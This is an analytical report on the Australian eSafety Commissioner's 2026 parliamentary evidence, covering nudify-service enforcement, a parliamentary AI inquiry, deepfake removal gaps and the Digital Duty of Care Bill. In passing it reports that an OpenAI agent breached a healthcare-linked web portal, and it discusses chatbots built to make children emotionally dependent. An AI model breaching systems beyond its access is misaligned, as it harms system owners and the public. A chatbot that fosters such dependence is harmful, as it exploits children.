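Her answer on the age limit is convincing, but her answer on 2024 is less complete. In October, Roberts suggested to her that X had already blocked the video in Australia when eSafety went further. She agreed that X had blocked it but denied that eSafety had gone further. In December, however, she said that the litigation had tested what "removal" meant in the Act and that geoblocking was where "we ended up landing". If geoblocking had been enough for eSafety from the start, there would have been little to litigate. So her statement that Americans are unaffected describes eSafety's position after the case better than its position during it.

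Inman Grant had sent Jordan's committee a letter and a written statement through the Australian embassy. She said the second letter had widened the dispute to laws and policies she had not made, and that the government had decided to handle it as a whole. She had not ruled out testifying in Washington and planned to get her own legal advice. Whitten asked twice whether she was worried about relations with the United States, but she did not fully answer. When he asked whether her dual citizenship might let the US compel her to appear, she joked that the Americans were "more focused on illegal immigrants right now", then conceded that it "would be cause for concern". Biometric Update reported the same month that she worried she might face charges.

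### May 2026: action against nudify services

In her May opening statement, Inman Grant said eSafety had begun another enforcement action the week before, against a nudify service "accessed by around 50,000 Australians per month". Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued direction to Argentina-based AI nudify service requiring implementation of* (2026) dates the action to 20 May and identifies the provider as based in Argentina. AAP's *Jury out on child ban compliance by social media giants* reported that she disclosed actions against two nudify services, one with as many as 100,000 Australian visits a month.

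Her figure for the Argentine service is probably too high. eSafety's own announcement (2026) put the traffic in March at nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month. One person can visit many times, so the number of people was presumably well below 40,000. Traffic had been rising sharply, which could explain part of the difference, but not why she referred to people rather than visits.

Figures for the British company that eSafety warned in September 2025 also differ between sources. eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026) refers to two sites with about 100,000 views a month from Australia. De Silva, in *Exploitative AI websites targeting Aussie kids could face $49m fine amid surge*, reported the views as 100,000 Australians. In December, Inman Grant told senators that the company had three apps and 100,000 downloads a month. All the versions suggest that the service was heavily used, but none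 shows how many people used it or how many fake images they made.

eSafety also applied different rules in the two cases. It warned the British company under the unlawful-material standard, but directed the Argentine company to comply with the codes on age-restricted material, the first such enforcement action under those codes. The direction required strong age checks, but adults could still make fake nudes of other adults. Senator Nita Green, who represented the government at the February hearing, repeated a commitment to restrict access to nudify services, which would need a new law.

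Some providers have chosen to leave Australia, as the British company did. Inman Grant told senators in December that eSafety had not blocked a video-chat site that left in similar circumstances, and that she had no specific power to block sites such as the message board 4chan. A withdrawal lasts only as long as the company chooses to maintain it, and users can get around any geoblocking with a VPN.

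She saw app stores as another way to act against these services. In February she announced that Apple had removed or warned more than 100 apps that pair strangers for video chats, after eSafety raised the risk to children. She said she would remind app stores that their code required them to do the same with nudify apps. She spoke more favourably of Apple than she had in July 2024.

Digital Policy Alert recorded three withdrawals by nudify services in June 2026. By October, eight services in total had either withdrawn from Australia or stayed and made it harder for children to get access.

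## The AI inquiry and the duty of care bill, late 2026

Two parliamentary committees considered the regulation of AI in late 2026. Inman Grant was due to appear before the first, which was holding a general inquiry into AI, in Sydney on 20 October. On 10 November she gave evidence to the second, which was examining the Digital Duty of Care Bill. The bill would make online services responsible for preventing foreseeable harm.

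### The AI inquiry

On 20 August 2026 both houses of Parliament voted to set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary committee with members from each house. The opposition had proposed it and the government agreed, according to the Liberal Party's *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. Labor MP Jo Briskey chaired the committee. Her deputy was Liberal senator Jonno Duniam, according to *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026).

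The committee had just over three months to cover 13 areas, from national security to copyright. Because the government had already ruled out a single AI law for the whole economy, Webb, Newcomb and colleagues at the law firm Clayton Utz expected the committee to test whether Australia's existing laws, including online safety law, left gaps (*From patchwork to playbook*, 2026).

The committee's first advice was mainly about security and copyright. In June, an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, had breached a web portal linked to Australia's healthcare system, but the public did not learn of this until September. On 12 October the committee wrote to the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, recommending that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent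 safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had apologised to the committee and said the company would support compulsory reporting of such incidents.

Independent senator David Pocock said that an adviser in the Prime Minister's office had checked and marked up the letter before the committee sent it, and he worried that the inquiry was "being used to serve a political purpose". The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported that the news agency AAP had seen the marked copy, and that the adviser had written "fine" on some passages. Briskey and Duniam insisted that the committee was independent. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, complained that members had let Kwon off too lightly. When Walsh appeared on 21 October, Duniam demanded to know why he hadn't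 sent the committee harder questions beforehand.

### The deepfakes eSafety may be unable to remove

eSafety's submission to the inquiry acknowledged a gap in its powers. A deepfake that isn't sexual can still cause deep distress, and the submission gave face swaps, fake dance videos and harmful memes as examples. But unless the material meets the threshold of one of the complaint schemes, eSafety "may be unable to seek its removal", according to The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026).

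Suppose someone puts a woman's face on a video of a drunk stranger shouting at a waiter, and her colleagues pass it around. If the video were a fake nude, she could use the image-based abuse scheme, which doesn't require her to prove any harm. Because it isn't intimate, she has to use the adult cyber abuse scheme. Under section 7 of the Online Safety Act, that scheme covers material only if it is menacing, harassing or offensive and an ordinary reasonable person would conclude that it was probably intended to cause her serious harm. Harm includes serious distress but not ordinary emotional reactions. A video that a colleague made as a joke might therefore cause her a lot of misery without meeting the test.

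A child would have a better chance, because the cyberbullying scheme doesn't require an intention to cause serious harm. The material must also have been meant to affect the child, but it only has to be likely to seriously humiliate, harass, intimidate or threaten them. The same face swap could therefore be removed if it shows a girl of 15 but stay up if it shows a woman of 25. The woman could still ask the platform to remove it under its own rules, or sue for defamation, but a court case is slow and expensive compared with a 24-hour removal notice.

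Without the threshold, eSafety could remove any upsetting face swap, including political satire, and would have to decide which jokes are acceptable. The difficulty is that the Act treats an intimate image as harmful in itself, but requires the victim of any other fake to show something about its maker's intention or its effect.

### Extremism, domestic abuse and chatbots

The submission also described harms that Inman Grant has said little about in her evidence at Senate Estimates. It warned that generative AI allows the "rapid, low-cost creation" of sophisticated extremist material, which could contribute to radicalisation. It said abusive partners could use AI for coercive control, a pattern of behaviour by which one person dominates another, for instance through financial abuse or impersonation. eSafety was concerned that victims of abuse might turn to chatbots for support instead of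 to experts trained to deal with trauma.

As The Queenslander reported them, these warnings describe what could happen and include no cases or counts. The claim about extremist material is the most straightforward, since AI makes text, images and video cheaper to produce. But more people will be radicalised only if the propaganda reaches and persuades them, and eSafety claimed only a "potential" for that. The submission's examples of coercive control are familiar forms of abuse that AI might make easier, but they don't show how often it does.

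How concerning it is that victims use chatbots depends partly on what they would otherwise have done. A chatbot is a poor substitute for a trained counsellor, but someone who would have told nobody may be better off asking a chatbot where to find help. Knowing how many victims use chatbots would not settle this without some evidence of what the chatbots tell them.

eSafety had firmer evidence on sexual deepfakes. It had helped to introduce a reporting system based in schools, in response to growing numbers of incidents in which teenage boys made fake sexual images of girls from publicly available photographs. It could also point to the eight nudify services that had left Australia or tightened their rules after enforcement action.

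### What the AI committee recommended

The committee published its final report in late November, with more than 40 recommendations. It supported a proposed AI safety regulator and wanted a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. It also wanted payment for creators whose work is used to train AI models, and penalties for companies that don't comply.

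The recommendation closest to eSafety's concerns was to give people more control over how AI-generated content uses their image, voice and likeness. Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* quotes a consumer educator at the security company TrendLife who welcomed it as protection against identity fraud. It could also help the woman in the face swap, because a right over her likeness needn't depend on whether the fake was sexual or how badly it upset her.

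How much the right would help depends on who enforces it. It would fill most of the gap in the submission if eSafety could issue removal notices, but if she had to go to court herself, she would be little better off than by suing for defamation. The recommendation is only advice to the government, and Dynamic Business's account of the report does not mention extremist material, coercive control or abuse victims who use chatbots.

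### The Digital Duty of Care Bill

The government introduced the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill on 15 October. Most of eSafety's complaint powers apply after someone has posted harmful material. The bill would instead make companies look for risks in their services and reduce them before anyone complains. Industry codes and standards already require this for some kinds of material, but the bill would put a general duty in the Online Safety Act.

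Its main requirements, as Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, describes them, are these:

- Services must protect Australians from threats of violence and rape, and from other conduct that could cause significant harm.
- They must give under-18s stronger protection from pornography and from material about suicide and eating disorders.
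- They must write a risk assessment every year and identify major design changes, such as endless scrolling, that create new harms.
- Users must be able to opt out of feeds chosen by an algorithm, and must prove their age to see pornography.

The duty covers AI chatbots as well as social media, games and apps, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. A chatbot provider would therefore have to consider its product's risks even if users never posted their conversations.

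Before passing the bill on 28 October, the House of Representatives broadened the bill's definition of harmful material and conduct. An amendment proposed by independent MP Kate Chaney, with government support, added the behaviour of chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy with children and encourage them to depend on the chatbot in place of human relationships. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* explains that children could still use AI chatbots, although TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* called the change a ban. Providers would have to protect children from this kind of design.

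The amendment is the closest Parliament has come to acting on Inman Grant's November 2024 warning about children who felt addicted to chatbots. It covers that dependence, while the March 2026 codes deal only with categories of harmful content.

It may be hard to enforce. Almost any friendly chatbot simulates some warmth, and a company can say it designed its product to be pleasant, not to replace anyone's friends. eSafety would probably need to see how the company trained and tested the chatbot, or how it measured success. A company that rewarded longer conversations with children, for example, would find its intentions harder to defend.

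The bill's most direct measure against nudify services is a removal notice for "fake nude material", which the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists among the bill's provisions. A removal notice applies to the image, so the tool that made it remains available. In 2024, Inman Grant asked for a broader power to act against apps whose main purpose is to cause harm.

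The general duty might cover the nudify tool, since it applies to apps. But a duty owed only to users would do little for the victim, because the user is usually the person doing the harm and the victim may never have heard of the service. Smalley describes the law as protecting Australians, and on that reading it would cover the victim too.

### The argument about censorship

Google, Meta, TikTok and Snapchat owner Snap told the Senate inquiry into the bill that it could lead to widespread censorship because platforms would remove lawful material to avoid any risk of liability. *Australia’s online safety chief rejects censorship fears over new bill* (Stan, 2026) reports that free speech groups said the bill gave the regulator too much power to decide what counts as harmful.

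Inman Grant rejected the companies' warning on 10 November, telling the committee that she had seen no sign of "over-censoring", particularly in the past two years. She said companies were trying to show users as much content as possible, whatever harm it did. iTnews' *eSafety rejects warning of internet bill chilling free speech* summarised her reasoning, which was that companies make their money from engagement. She attributed most excessive removals to automated moderation with no human checks, not to pressure from regulators.

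The point about money is a good one, because a platform that removes too much loses posts that keep people watching. Her evidence about the past two years is less convincing. The duty of care did not exist then, so companies had no reason to respond to it. A regulator that takes complaints about harmful material is also poorly placed to notice when lawful posts disappear, because their writers would usually complain to the platform.

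Her explanation for excessive removals also partly supports the companies' position. A platform with millions of posts a day would probably use automated moderation to comply with the new duty. If unchecked automation already removes too much, the law's large fines could lead to more excessive removals unless companies also hire people to check the results.

The companies had their own reasons to exaggerate. On 9 November a senior Google executive in Australia said that the age-check rule could force the company to block under-18s from Gmail. The warning had some basis, because the rule applied where children risked seeing pornography, and anyone can attach a pornographic picture to an email. That is a reason to word the rule more carefully or exclude email, but it doesn't show that the whole bill was a mistake.

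Inman Grant was closer to her critics on the bill's wording than the headlines suggested. She said that if Parliament found the bill too vague, a tighter definition of harm would make the law easier for eSafety to enforce. eSafety had already faced this problem in its 2024 case against X, which depended partly on what "removal" meant in the existing Act.

### The Senate committee and the final vote

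The committee that questions Inman Grant at Senate Estimates also conducted the inquiry, with Varun Ghosh of Labor as chair. Labor held three of the six seats, the Liberals two and the Greens one. The two Liberals were Dean Smith and Sarah Henderson, who had challenged Inman Grant in February over the 4.7 million accounts. Pocock and Tyron Whitten of One Nation took part without being full members.

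The committee had to consider many objections besides the companies'. Its report, published in November, examined whether the bill's central standard was clear enough and how the bill defined harm to adults and children. It also discussed whether services should have to consider privacy and cost when meeting the duty, and how age checks would affect privacy and access to lawful services.

In a part on "excluded material", the report also discussed public health information, harm reduction, public interest material and religious material. Exclusions like these bear on the censorship dispute. For example, an automated filter could fail to distinguish a web page that tells drug users how to avoid an overdose from one that encourages drug use. If the law clearly excludes the first page, a company has less reason to remove it for fear of a fine.

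The government still needed votes from outside its party to pass the bill in the Senate, and on 24 November it reached a deal with the Greens, according to The Queenslander's *Social media overhaul poised to pass as deal reached* (2026). Parliament passed the bill the next day.

The maximum fine seems to have grown considerably in the last two weeks. It was A$109 million when Inman Grant gave evidence, more than twice the A$49.5 million for breaching a code or standard. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reported that the law as passed could expose technology companies to fines of several billion dollars. Australians also gained new powers to pursue damages, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026), so enforcement will not depend entirely on eSafety.

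Larger fines strengthen both sides of the censorship argument. Meta or Google could easily pay A$109 million, so a fine of that size might not change how they design their products. But a company facing a fine in the billions also has more reason to remove anything doubtful.

### Powers to examine AI systems

An obvious weakness of annual risk assessments is that the companies write them. In her November statement marking ten years in the role, Inman Grant said regulators needed stronger technical skills and a better view of the "underlying systems, processes and outcomes" of online services, as Telecompaper reported. She wanted regulators to be able to examine platforms and AI systems for themselves.

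The February dispute over the 4.7 million accounts illustrates the problem with relying on companies' own answers, as eSafety did. The problem is worse with AI chatbots, because a company can describe its safeguards accurately without knowing how often they fail, and a regulator that reads only the description will not find out either.

The new law gives her some of what she wanted. The bill that went to the Senate committee included schemes for access to companies' data and provisions on "sock puppet identities", which are invented accounts used to see what a service shows a particular kind of user. For instance, someone could set up an account as a 13-year-old and record how a chatbot responds when the child says she has no friends. That would test the finished product, but an investigator would need internal documents or access to the model to find out what the company knew about the problem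 or why it had trained the chatbot to answer that way.

The AI committee's October proposal to put independent experts inside AI companies could provide some of that access. But the proposal was a response to a security breach, and experts looking for agents that break into government systems wouldn't necessarily check whether chatbots upset children.

### The proposed AI regulator and her departure

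The government's plan for an AI safety regulator raises the same question of which body should look for which problems. Albanese announced mandatory safety and security protections for AI on 10 November, the day Inman Grant appeared before the Senate committee. The government had already created an Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department and promised compulsory standards. In August, Webb and colleagues expected legislation early in 2027. That legislation would be the natural place to set out how a new regulator and eSafety would share the work.

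Some cases are easy to assign to one regulator. An AI agent that breaks into a healthcare portal seems a matter for the new regulator, while Parliament has just put chatbots that make children dependent under the law that eSafety enforces. The Grok investigation is harder to assign. eSafety is examining whether xAI broke the rules on child sexual abuse material, but a regulator responsible for the safety of AI models would also want to know why the model could produce it. The two regulators could both investigate and give xAI conflicting instructions, or each could leave the work to the other.

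Inman Grant will probably not be in office to settle this. Her term ends on 15 January 2027, about seven weeks after Parliament passed the duty of care, and most of the enforcement will fall to whoever comes next. McConvey reported in October that the government could put a committee in charge of eSafety to enforce the new law, after a decade in which Inman Grant had done most of the work herself. Sharing the role might also make the office less dependent on one public figure, whom critics such as Jim Jordan have been able to single out.
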